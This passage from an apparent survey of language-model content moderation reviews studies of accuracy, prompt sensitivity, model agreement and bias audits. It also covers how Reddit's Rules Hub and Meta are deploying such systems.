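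These problems get worse on live comments. When Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on new comments, of which moderators remove about 2%, precision fell to 6%. They warn against taking that figure literally, because moderators may never have seen many of the comments. In an earlier Reddit study they cite, a tool flagged comments that moderators had left up, and the moderators said they would have removed 95% of them.

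Kumar and colleagues also report that showing GPT-3.5 the comment being replied to corrected 35% of its errors. But they tried this only on comments the model had got wrong. Since it could answer only yes or no, any changed answer was a correction, and the test couldn't measure how many right answers the extra text would have made wrong.

Moderators also want to encourage good comments, and models seem worse at recognising those. For *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Half had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% of their subreddit, and half came from the bottom 70%. The researchers measured how well models could tell the two groups apart using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a popular comment above an ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5.

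The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when given the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit. A much smaller model trained separately on each subreddit scored 0.74. With plain prompts, the general-purpose models missed over 80% of the popular comments. They tended to reject short jokes, casual swearing and references that only regulars would understand, and to overrate answers that sounded authoritative but were wrong on forums such as r/AskHistorians. Picking the less toxic comment scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

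Upvotes are a rough measure of what a community values, since early comments get more of them than late ones. The comments date from 2016 and 2017. The newest prompted model was GPT-5-mini, so current models may do better. Still, the task was roughly like applying the rule "be good", because the prompts described each community without giving its rules. Goyal and colleagues found that adding worked examples or a list of human values to the prompts helped somewhat, but training on the community's own votes helped more.

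### When the prompt or the model changes

Majumdar and colleagues varied how much of the policy the prompt included but didn't test rewording on its own. Gemma made the same decision about whether to flag a post at every level of detail for 95% of the random posts, and Qwen did so for 96%, but nearly all of those posts were harmless and easy to leave alone. Gemma's decision changed on about 50 posts and Qwen's on about 40, while each model flagged fewer than 40 with the full policy. Changed decisions were therefore common among posts that required judgment. Many of the changes were improvements, since the extra detail removed false alarms.

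Palla and colleagues tried to vary the wording of a policy without changing its content. They used 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists on a music platform. Moderators had labelled each request as acceptable or as breaking a particular policy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the requests using several versions of the policy. It did best when the policy had sections and bullet points, and worst when the wording was long-winded. Changing the policy's file format also affected the model's accuracy.

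Long-winded wording did harm, but average accuracy rose when Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policies in stages. Some categories gained much more than others. These findings agree with the Bluesky results and suggest that moderators should add exceptions and cut padding.

The version with altered punctuation and the one with more concise phrasing were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%. But the model answered some of the same requests differently with each, and its accuracy in individual categories also differed. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate systems disagree about individual cases.

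Suppose the gardening forum tries two wordings of its advertising rule on 100 posts, and the reader model gets 90 right with each:

| | Right with wording B | Wrong with wording B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with wording A** | 84 | 6 |
| **Wrong with wording A** | 6 | 4 |

The scores are identical, but 12 posts get a different result depending on which wording the moderators choose. In general, if a model is wrong about a share *e* of posts under each wording, the two sets of answers can differ on between 0 and 2*e* of the posts. With accuracy of about 79%, as in the playlist test, the upper limit is 42%.

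A member whose removed post is among the 12 has a fair complaint, because the wording the moderators used is no more accurate than the other. But the disagreement also shows the moderators which posts to check. If they read those 12 themselves, they correct six mistakes and leave only the four that both wordings produce. CoPE's developers used a similar comparison to find unclear wording in their policies.

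A developer's update to a model can cause the same problem even when the rule stays the same. In Kumar and colleagues' test, median recall fell from 63% to 40% between the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5, while precision rose from 75% to 83% and F1 dropped from 0.68 to 0.53. A forum using the model would have become much more lenient by June without its moderators choosing to.

### When two models read the same policy

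Majumdar and colleagues compared the labels that Gemma and Qwen gave to the posts Bluesky had moderated. They measured agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC1, which allows for the fact that two models would sometimes agree by chance:

AC1 = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the models agree, and *p*ₑ is an estimate of chance agreement. *p*ₑ is the sum of *s*(1 − *s*) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one, where *s* is the average share of posts that the two models put in a category. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

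Gemma and Qwen had an agreement score of 0.78. With about ten labels to choose from, they would rarely agree by chance, so this means they gave the same label to roughly four posts in five. Agreement was higher on the other sets, where more posts were harmless.

When most posts are harmless, different agreement statistics can give very different scores for the same answers. Suppose two models judge 100 gardening posts. They both allow 92 and both flag two, and each flags three that the other allows. They agree on 94 posts, and AC1 is 0.93. Cohen's kappa, an older statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.37. La Cava and Tagarelli found a score of only 0.25 among their six models on Mastodon, but they used a statistic related to kappa, and most of their posts were harmless. The six models may well have agreed less than Gemma and Qwen did, but comparing the two scores doesn't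 tell us how much less.

To find out whether the models had similar reasons, Majumdar and colleagues asked them to quote the parts of the policy that supported each decision. They counted how often each model quoted each of the policy's 177 rules. Gemma and Qwen quoted much the same rules when they gave the same label (rank correlation 0.82), but less so when their labels differed (0.58).

Some of that drop is inevitable, because a model that labels a post "porn" will naturally quote the definition of porn. The models also quoted rules only after answering, so the quotations may be justifications rather than causes. But they do show where parts of a policy conflict. One user wrote that "punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma called this a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen allowed it as political opinion and quoted the exemption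 for vigorous debate. When another user wrote "Kill it with fire!" about the US government, the models did the reverse, with Gemma quoting the exemption and Qwen quoting the rule against violence.

So neither model was simply stricter than the other. The policy contains a prohibition and an exception that both seem to apply, and no rule for which takes precedence. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements to see which model had done better, and they often disagreed too. When one model labelled a post rude and the other allowed it, the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. A better model couldn't resolve the conflict in the policy, because the policy's owners have to decide which provision should apply.

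Researchers can also overlook this kind of disagreement by treating their own view as the correct answer. In one Mastodon post, a user said they would happily endorse "a slut for President" because they cared about a candidate's values and work, and people could sleep with whomever they liked. One model judged the post acceptable. La Cava and Tagarelli present this as a clear mistake, since the server banned sexism and the other models had flagged the word. But the user was arguing against judging women by their sex lives, and many moderators would have left the post up.

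### Examples and past decisions

Moderators can show a model posts they have already judged instead of describing a rule in more detail. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with ten examples of each label, taken from Bluesky's past decisions, and ten harmless posts. The prompt kept the short definitions but left out the guidelines and details.

The examples that worked best were typical ones, meaning posts close to the average for their label. With these, Gemini scored 0.59 on random posts, compared with 0.60 with the full written policy. A single extra false alarm would account for the difference. Gemma flagged more posts and found 92% of the violations instead of 67%, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31.

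Across ten models, examples chosen to resemble the post under review led to false alarms on 28.7% of random posts, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. In many of the extra false alarms, the models flagged posts as rude. The researchers suspect that the models were matching superficial features, such as a swear word that appeared in both the post and an example.

Adding examples to the prompt also makes moderation slower and more expensive, because the model must process them all, including the pictures, for every post. Gemma ran about six and a half times slower, and the cost of running GPT-5.6 on the whole test rose from about $63 to $2,000. When the prompt contained examples, Gemini refused to process 11.4% of the posts Bluesky had moderated, presumably because some examples were explicit. A detailed written policy looks like the better choice for most platforms.

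*Case as Judge* (2026) goes much further and removes the written policy from the decision altogether. Its system, CaseLaw, comes from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, and works as follows:

1. A model called NoteCap condenses a post into a short description and keeps the exact wording of any suspicious phrases.
2. Software compares the description with a library of 40,000 past cases and retrieves the 16 most similar.
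3. Each of these cases votes for its own label, provided that it is similar enough to the new post. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected cases. They don't need to retrain a model or rewrite a prompt.

The researchers tested CaseLaw on posts that set men and women against each other, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then added exemptions to the policy, which changed the right answer for a fifth of the posts. The table gives precision and recall as percentages, averaged over the four levels.

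| | Original policy: precision / recall | Revised policy: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Trained model that also sees similar cases | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

CaseLaw's score barely fell after the change, while the trained models' scores fell by more than ten points. Policy-as-prompt's score fell less than theirs but was low to begin with. The prompted model was a fairly small one from Alibaba, and subtle hostility between the sexes is a hard subject, so a stronger model might have done better.

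The comparison after the change gives CaseLaw an advantage, though, because people relabelled the affected cases in its library, and the prompted model had no such help. If the revision affected a fifth of the library, as it did of the whole dataset, they relabelled about 8,000 cases, which is far more work than editing a sentence in a prompt. Experts also had to write the exemptions before anyone could relabel the cases, so CaseLaw replaces the policy text only when posts are being judged. Users would still need a written version, because they can't consult 40,000 cases before posting.

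The same work also tests consistency by running three general-purpose models in NoteCap's place, five times each on the same posts with the same prompt. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent of the three, the five cases retrieved as most similar changed between runs for 11.6% of harmless posts and 7.6% of other posts. Overall precision and recall barely changed, so a platform tracking only those scores would have missed the differences between runs. NoteCap retrieved the same cases every time.

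### Specialised models and hard cases

Some developers train models specifically for moderation, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard. Majumdar and colleagues tested two other specialised models, though not that one, with poor results. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored only 0.24 on random posts when given Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose model it came from scored 0.44.

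Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, is meant to accept any policy, as CoPE is. It flagged 34% of random posts and scored 0.13. The set-up may explain these results more than specialised training does. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per label, and flagged the post if any answer was yes, which gave it ten chances to flag a post wrongly. It also has only 3 billion parameters, while the general-purpose model they compared it with has 24 billion.

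The length of a model's reasoning might indicate which decisions are difficult. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, gave 1,854 people and six reasoning models pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair more clearly broke a policy on hate speech. When both posts contained the same slur, people couldn't simply pick the one with the worse word. They took 31% longer to decide, and the models' reasoning was between 51% and 306% longer.

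Davidson compared the effort that people and models put into their decisions, so the finding doesn't mean that they chose the same posts. It does suggest that a platform could send a post to a moderator whenever the model reasons for unusually long, but the evidence for doing this post by post is weak. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the kinds of slur they contained, people's average times and the models' average reasoning lengths had correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. For individual decisions, the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.19, so one measure explains less than 4% of the variation in the other. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, since people answering an online survey get distracted. For now, the length of a model's reasoning is better for identifying the kinds of post a policy handles badly than the individual posts that need a second look.

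## Audits of bias in moderation by language models

A language model can moderate a forum's posts accurately overall and still treat some members badly. Researchers audit for this by keeping the rule the same, changing one thing about the posts and comparing the errors. They may vary who wrote a post, which group it is about, or its dialect or language.

A biased model can silence people by removing their harmless posts, or leave people unprotected by missing harmful posts that target them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that it misses (1 minus recall). Suppose a model classifies 100 posts about each of two religious groups, and half the posts about each group are hateful.

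| | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 90% | 18% | 2% |
| Group B | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 90% | 2% | 18% |

An audit that compared only accuracy would find no bias, even though the model removes nearly one in five harmless posts about group A and leaves up nearly one in five attacks on group B.

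### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities use slurs among themselves to express pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming a slur. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether moderation systems can tell reclaimed uses from insults. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming that its author was also a member. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses.

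The audit covered four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). It included nothing newer than the 2024 generation. For comparison, Chance and Chang added Perspective API, an older Google service that scores comments for toxicity and is being retired. The general-purpose models labeled each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard can't give those labels, so the researchers counted a flag from them as "derogatory".

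They measured agreement with the community's majority using Cohen's kappa, which has the same formula as Gwet's AC1 but estimates chance agreement from how often each side uses each label. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative score means it is worse. Suppose the community calls 59 of 100 posts reclaimed, a model calls 40 reclaimed, and the two agree on 55. Chance agreement is 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 0.48, so kappa is (0.55 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 0.13. A model that called every post reclaimed would be right more often, on 59 posts, but its kappa would be 0 because it wouldn't distinguish reclaimed posts from the rest.

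The systems' kappas for the three slurs combined ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word. Nearly every system scored below zero on the n-word, where Llama's 0.04 was the highest score. The audit can't show why, but these errors mostly harm Black users.

WildGuard flagged every post that used reclaimed language. This is a reason not to use it on a forum, but it does not prove that WildGuard fails at its main purpose, which is to catch harmful requests to chatbots. Llama Guard's errors are harder to excuse because its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a friendly greeting between members of a community does not do.

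### What happened when the prompt defined reclaiming

Chance and Chang then tried a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. A model that applied these definitions should have moved closer to the community's labels. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama and WildLlama. Llama Guard and WildGuard couldn't use the definitions. The paper describes Omni-Moderation as a system that returns scores but also reports written explanations from it, so its results should be treated with some caution.

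ShieldGemma takes a policy as part of its input, and Chance and Chang added a sentence stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang describe the drop as uniform and say it didn't help ShieldGemma distinguish the two uses. That seems too harsh, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, but the exception shouldn't have lowered the estimate for derogatory ones.

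They conclude that definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. With the longer prompt, the explanations used many words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", and "reclamatory" became one of the most distinctive words in explanations of *derogatory* labels. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that correctly rejects a post might write that the slur is not reclamatory, and word counts can't separate such explanations from confused ones.

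The two prompts differed in more than the definitions. Only the long one told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the human judges had assumed. It also cast the model as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a moderation assistant. Some of the disagreement under the short prompt may therefore come from missing information, and the definitions may not explain all of the change between prompts. A forum such as r/BlackPeopleTwitter, which verifies its members' race, could tell a model whether an author belongs to the community, but most platforms don't have that information.

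### Five commercial services

Many websites buy a ready-made moderation service instead of writing a prompt. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five of these services between March and August 2024, using over five million queries in English. Google's service is the only one whose developer discloses that it runs on a language model, PaLM 2, from 2023. Perspective API uses an older type of text classifier, and Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI reveal little about the models behind their services. Each service scores text against its own fixed categories, and the website decides what score is high enough to act on.

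The table compares two of the four datasets. One contains hateful and harmless statements, many of them written by a machine, that mostly avoid slurs. The other contains short posts with explicit language.

| | Implicit: harmless flagged | Implicit: hateful missed | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
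| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective API | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

All five services missed far more hate when it was implicit and flagged far more harmless posts when the language was explicit. On the implicit statements, Google and Perspective were right almost equally often (63% and 62%), but Perspective let three quarters of the hateful statements through while Google also flagged two in five harmless ones. (OpenAI's error rates on these statements would imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper gives 70%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.)

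Results sometimes differed greatly between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 implicit statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. To test whether the names of groups were responsible, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the name in thousands of sentences, for example from a majority group to a minority. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people usually lowered the score compared with words for white people. A service that links a group's name with harmless text will probably miss more attacks on that group. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

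The researchers also read about 2,000 of the services' errors. The false alarms included many neutral sentences that only named a group, and replies that argued against hate. But about a tenth of OpenAI's apparent false alarms looked hateful to the researchers, so small gaps between groups may come from the labels.

### The same insults aimed at 125 groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems score hateful sentences about different groups. Real posts about different groups differ in many ways, and one group may attract harder cases, so the study used a template to aim the same 7,668 English sentences at each of 125 groups. Four of the systems were general-purpose language models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The other three were Mistral's moderation service, which runs on a small language model; OpenAI's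 moderation service, whose design OpenAI doesn't disclose; and Perspective API. The table gives average hate scores for two of the groups.

| | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
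| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Fasching and Lelkes emphasise the gaps between systems, such as 0.943 against 0.417 for "woke people". Those gaps probably exaggerate how differently the systems would act, because each system uses its own scale. OpenAI's service flags a sentence at around 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629, so OpenAI's average of 0.417 for "woke people" is still just high enough to be flagged. Gaps within a single system are easier to interpret. For example, OpenAI's service scored the same insults almost twice as high when the target was Christians.

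Whether such a difference in scores is bias depends on the platform's rule. Many platforms protect people from attacks on their religion but not on their opinions, and a model that follows such a policy should score the two kinds of attack differently. Fasching and Lelkes gave the models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see the models' own. The models therefore scored the same sentences, but each could apply a different rule. Averaged over all the systems, insults about sexual orientation scored 0.82 and insults about race 0.79, compared with 0.58 for social class and 0.56 for education. A forum that wanted to protect poorer members from contempt would have to put that in its policy and then test whether the model followed it.

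The systems also disagreed about praise. For sentences like "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude's approach would catch sarcastic racism, but also many reclaimed uses of slurs. Mistral's service scored sentences praising members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99. Fasching and Lelkes count these as false positives, though many moderators would remove such posts.

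People don't post sentences quite like these, and it would be useful to compare the models' judgments of them with people's own. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, they have begun a follow-up that makes this comparison.

### Changing the speaker

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) kept the text of a post and added signs, stated or implied, of the author's ethnicity. The models' verdicts on hate speech sometimes flipped, more often for some ethnicities than for others. An earlier version (2024) tested four language models in English and found them particularly unreliable with dialects.

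Larger models changed their verdicts less often, which gives some reason to hope that newer models do better. Newer models still need testing, though, and Chance and Chang's 2026 audit used models from 2024.

A verdict that changes with the speaker's ethnicity isn't always a mistake. Use of the n-word by a Black member and by a white stranger can deserve different verdicts, and a model that ignored the speaker would get one of them wrong. For a threat, the speaker's ethnicity shouldn't matter. Before auditing a model by varying the speaker's ethnicity, a forum has to decide which of its rules depend on who is speaking.

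### Giving the moderator a personality

Prompts often begin by assigning the model a role. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this can matter by assigning models each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which are based on traits such as extraversion or introversion. Each prompt described a personality, presented a post and asked whether it was hate speech. The study used four small open models of the 2024 generation, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

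On a collection of about 20,000 tweets, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave different answers for 63% of them when assigned the Myers-Briggs personality type ENFP than when assigned ESFP, which differs in a single trait. Its answers differed for only 8% of the tweets between INTJ and ISTJ, which are more analytical types.

As an ESFP, the model favoured "yes" for every tweet, so its 63% disagreement with the ENFP version is the share of tweets to which the ENFP version answered "no". The personality had moved the model's threshold for answering "yes", in the ESFP case so far that the model stopped distinguishing between tweets. This was more likely to happen because every tweet was either hateful or merely offensive, and the prompt didn't define the difference.

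The models' assigned personalities didn't imitate people well. In a survey of 293 students and staff at a university, "feeling" types tended to call more posts hateful than "thinking" types did, but in the models, the thinking types were more confident that posts were hateful. Few moderators will put a personality type in a prompt, but some methods depend on a model playing people with different views. Those methods need checking against real people, as Dong and colleagues did when they simulated raters to find ambiguous rules.

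### Political bias in both directions

Giving a model a political persona has a similar effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, detected more of the hate aimed at the left or the right when their assigned persona was on that side. For another model, left-wing personas raised detection regardless of the target.

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared ordinary models with "uncensored" ones, which have had little safety training. The uncensored models were less accurate (64.1% against 69.0%). Political personas also swayed them more, although some people expect uncensored models to be more neutral. Both kinds performed unevenly across target groups, misread irony and were too confident in their answers.

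These experiments show that a prompt can push a model either way, but not which way a model leans when nobody assigns it a side. Fasching and Lelkes's sentences offer a hint about Mistral's moderation service, which gave a score of 0.957 to sentences praising "alt-right members", while praise for "commies" averaged less than 0.035 across the systems. But GPT-4o gave the alt-right sentences a score of zero, and the two groups aren't direct counterparts, since many people associate the alt-right with racism. A fairer test would take real posts that attack one party, swap in the other party's name and details, and check whether a model with the same written policy removes both versions.

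### Languages other than English

All the audits described so far that measured error rates used English posts. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua, some of them at Meta, TikTok and OpenAI. The interviews explain why errors are likely in these languages, but they don't measure error rates or test any particular generation of model.

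Part of the problem is that people change their vocabulary faster than companies update their data. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people spread hatred with the Swahili word *madoadoa*, meaning spots. By the 2022 election, they had switched to phrases from a popular song about not taking orders. A researcher in Tanzania wanted to study the change but couldn't get the posts because platforms restrict access. Companies sometimes fill such gaps with machine translation or old texts. Quechua specialists complained about training data from outdated Bible translations, which probably include few of the insults people use now.

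Grammar also causes moderation errors. Tamil, Swahili and Quechua pack a lot of meaning into long words built from a single root, and moderation software often reduces words to their roots before classifying them. In Tamil, this can turn a word for nipples that is common in sexual harassment into the word for "sprout", so the software misses the harassment. Current language models don't usually reduce words this way, so this error mainly affects older systems, but the shortage of good examples affects both.

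Earlier research cited by Shahid and colleagues found that Perspective API underestimates toxicity in Swahili and Hindi. Other work found that it scores the same content as more toxic in German than in other languages. The same tool can therefore leave speakers of some languages exposed to abuse and lead to the wrongful removal of posts in others. A single figure for "non-English" performance would hide this difference. A better audit would have native speakers write equivalent posts in each language, then compare the rates of missed violations and wrongly flagged posts under one policy.

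### People who moderate with AI advice

The human moderators that platforms often count on to catch a model's mistakes have biases too. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied these biases in *Power Echoes*, using disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. They took 100 real disputes and made small changes to one side's statement, such as adding that something "is the platform's rule". Fifty people then judged which side to support, 70 times each. Half worked alone, and half saw advice that they believed came from AI.

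The researchers wrote the advice themselves, without a model, from the reasons that Dianping's volunteer moderators had given. The study is therefore about how people respond to advice they think comes from AI.

People working alone shifted towards the business after five of the changes. Some shifted that way even when the customer gained the extra argument. One participant called a business's threats "normal or official" and a customer's threats emotional. The table shows how each bias changed with the advice.

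| Added to a statement | Bias towards the business, working alone | With "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A threat of consequences | Yes | Smaller |
| An offer or demand of compensation | Yes | Smaller |
| Irrelevant extra length | Yes | Smaller |
| Technical language | Yes | No longer significant |
| An appeal to the platform's rules | Yes | Larger |
| A link to an outside source | Not significant | New |

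The advice seems to have helped by directing people's attention to the substance of the dispute. When a statement contained a threat, support for customers was 12 percentage points higher with advice than without it. But when a statement appealed to the rules, advice raised support for businesses by 8 points. The links led nowhere, yet one participant trusted them in the belief that the AI had verified them. A business that wanted to win disputes could learn to cite rules and add links, and AI advice would make this tactic more effective.

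The experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of calling it AI, because nobody received the same advice under a human moderator's name. The advice was also designed to agree with the volunteers' majority, whereas a real model would sometimes be wrong. All the participants were in China, and most were in their twenties. Li and colleagues suggest hiding which side is the business, which a platform could try without AI.

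### Auditing the rule itself

These audits test how models enforce rules, not whether rules drafted by a model are biased. Even perfect enforcement can't correct an unfair rule. If a chatbot wrote "no slurs" for a forum of gay gardeners and a reader model applied the rule without mistakes, both error rates would be zero, but the forum would lose friendly greetings that use reclaimed slurs as well as insults. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy is similar. It prohibits racial slurs and allows positive references to protected groups, but it didn't exempt reclaimed slurs until Chance and Chang added a sentence about them.

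To audit how a model drafts rules, researchers would have to vary the forum instead of the post. They could ask the model to write rules for several forums whose descriptions differ only in who the members are. People from each community would decide in advance which of a fixed set of posts are harmless, so that the drafts could be judged against an independent standard. Other people would then apply each draft to the posts. If the drafts forbade more of one community's harmless posts than another's, the model would have a drafting bias, and changing the model that applies the rules wouldn't fix it.

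## What happened when platforms put these systems to use

In 2026, Reddit and Meta expanded their use of language models to enforce rules. At both companies, people still write the rules, and a model decides what a rule means for a particular post.

| | Reddit's Rules Hub | Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes the rule** | The subreddit's moderators, on top of Reddit's content policy | Meta's policy staff |
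| **Interprets it** | A language model built into Reddit's tools | Language models, older classifiers and human reviewers |
| **Can override a decision** | The subreddit's moderators | Meta's staff, at least in appeals over disabled accounts |
| **Reports the results** | Reddit, and moderators who post about it | Meta, and employees who talk to journalists |

Rules Hub and Meta's models are hard to judge because most of what is known about them comes from the companies or from people whose work the models affect. Majumdar and colleagues could check Bluesky's moderation because its posts and labels are public.

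### Judging a post by a rule's intent

Reddit announced Rules Hub in August 2026. Moderators write a rule in plain language, and a model judges whether a post or comment goes against the rule's "intent". Moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether it sends a suspected violation to their queue, filters it or removes it, according to *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026). (On Reddit, filtering normally means hiding a post until a moderator has looked at it.) Moderators can also preview a rule on older posts before switching it on, and read logs of what the system did and why.

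A subreddit can therefore give the model more authority over some rules than others. The gardening forum could let the model remove gift-card scams on its own but only queue posts that might be unkind to beginners.

Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that Reddit tested Rules Hub for a few months with moderators from more than 700 communities. The testers included members of Reddit's Mod Council, a group of moderators the company consults. In August, Reddit opened the tool to all newly created subreddits and planned a wider release later in the year. It said Rules Hub wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

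Those 700 communities are less than 1% of Reddit's total, and moderators who join a council are probably more engaged than most. The number also doesn't measure how well the tool worked. An error rate would help, as would the share of moderators who chose automatic removal, since moderators are unlikely to choose it for a tool they don't trust.

Starting with new communities makes sense in one way, because mistakes will do less harm in a new subreddit than in a large one. There is no existing set-up to break, and there are few members to annoy. But mistakes will also be harder to foresee, because a new subreddit has no older posts on which to preview a rule. Its founder also has no difficult cases to learn from yet, and judging such cases was what helped the experts in He and colleagues' study most.

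Reddit doesn't appear to draft rules for these founders. Its closest feature, which PiunikaWeb (2026) described in March, uses AI to suggest removal reasons, the explanations moderators give people whose posts they take down. The same update added training for new moderators and a check that warns people before they post a link that breaks a community's rules. A removal reason explains a single decision, but members may learn a rule mainly from such explanations. If moderators always accept the suggested wording, the model will have some influence over what members think the rule is.

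Companies may soon start more communities. In October 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out his plans at Mod World, the company's event for moderators. *At Mod World, Reddit's CEO Just Gave Brands More Reasons* (Csutoras, 2026) argues that these plans give brands a stronger reason to build their own subreddits. A brand that writes the rule "keep it constructive" might be happy with a model that treats complaints about its products as unconstructive.

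### Two rules out of eight

Some moderators who already rely on Automod were unimpressed. According to Scott in the newsletter *Reddit mods*, one wrote on r/modnews, where Reddit announces changes to its moderation tools, that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules and that "Automod is load bearing." Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod but said the goal was still to move communities to Rules Hub.

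This is one moderator's complaint, and Scott doesn't list the six rules that Rules Hub couldn't enforce. But it is plausible, because many community rules depend on information that isn't in the post. The Boston musicians' server limits promotion to two posts per event, which means counting earlier posts, and the plant traders require verification photos. If the six rules were like these, Reddit would have to give the model more information, such as the author's earlier posts, because even a more intelligent model couldn't enforce them without it.

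Automod is also useful for rules that don't require interpreting a post. Many subreddits use it to hold back posts from new accounts or from people with little karma, the points that users earn from upvotes. These thresholds stop a lot of spam but also block genuine newcomers, and Reddit wants communities to rely on them less. A model replacing them would have to tell spammers from beginners by reading their posts, which is harder than checking an account's age.

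Rules Hub and two related tools will eventually replace only the part of Automod that enforces rules, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements and proven them in partnership with moderators. It could keep this promise by running Automod and Rules Hub on the same posts in a subreddit and asking the subreddit's moderators to judge every post that the two handled differently.

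Reddit is also restricting outside programs' access to its data and moving trusted automation onto its own developer platform. One reply to an objection from Neumann and colleagues was that moderators who dislike how a model treats their rules can use a different one. Reddit's changes weaken that reply, because whether moderators can switch models will depend on what the company allows on its platform.

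### Meta's shift to language models

In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) said that the company was testing language models for enforcement, and that one had outperformed its existing software and reviewers at detecting fake celebrity accounts. On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy such systems across its apps over the next few years, introducing each one only after it had consistently done better than current methods. The company would also rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

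Meta's content policy, the Community Standards, would stay the same. "People design the policies," the company wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). People would also train and monitor the models and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

The Financial Times reported that by June language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The share covers only work that people would otherwise have done, and classifiers already did much of Meta's moderation.

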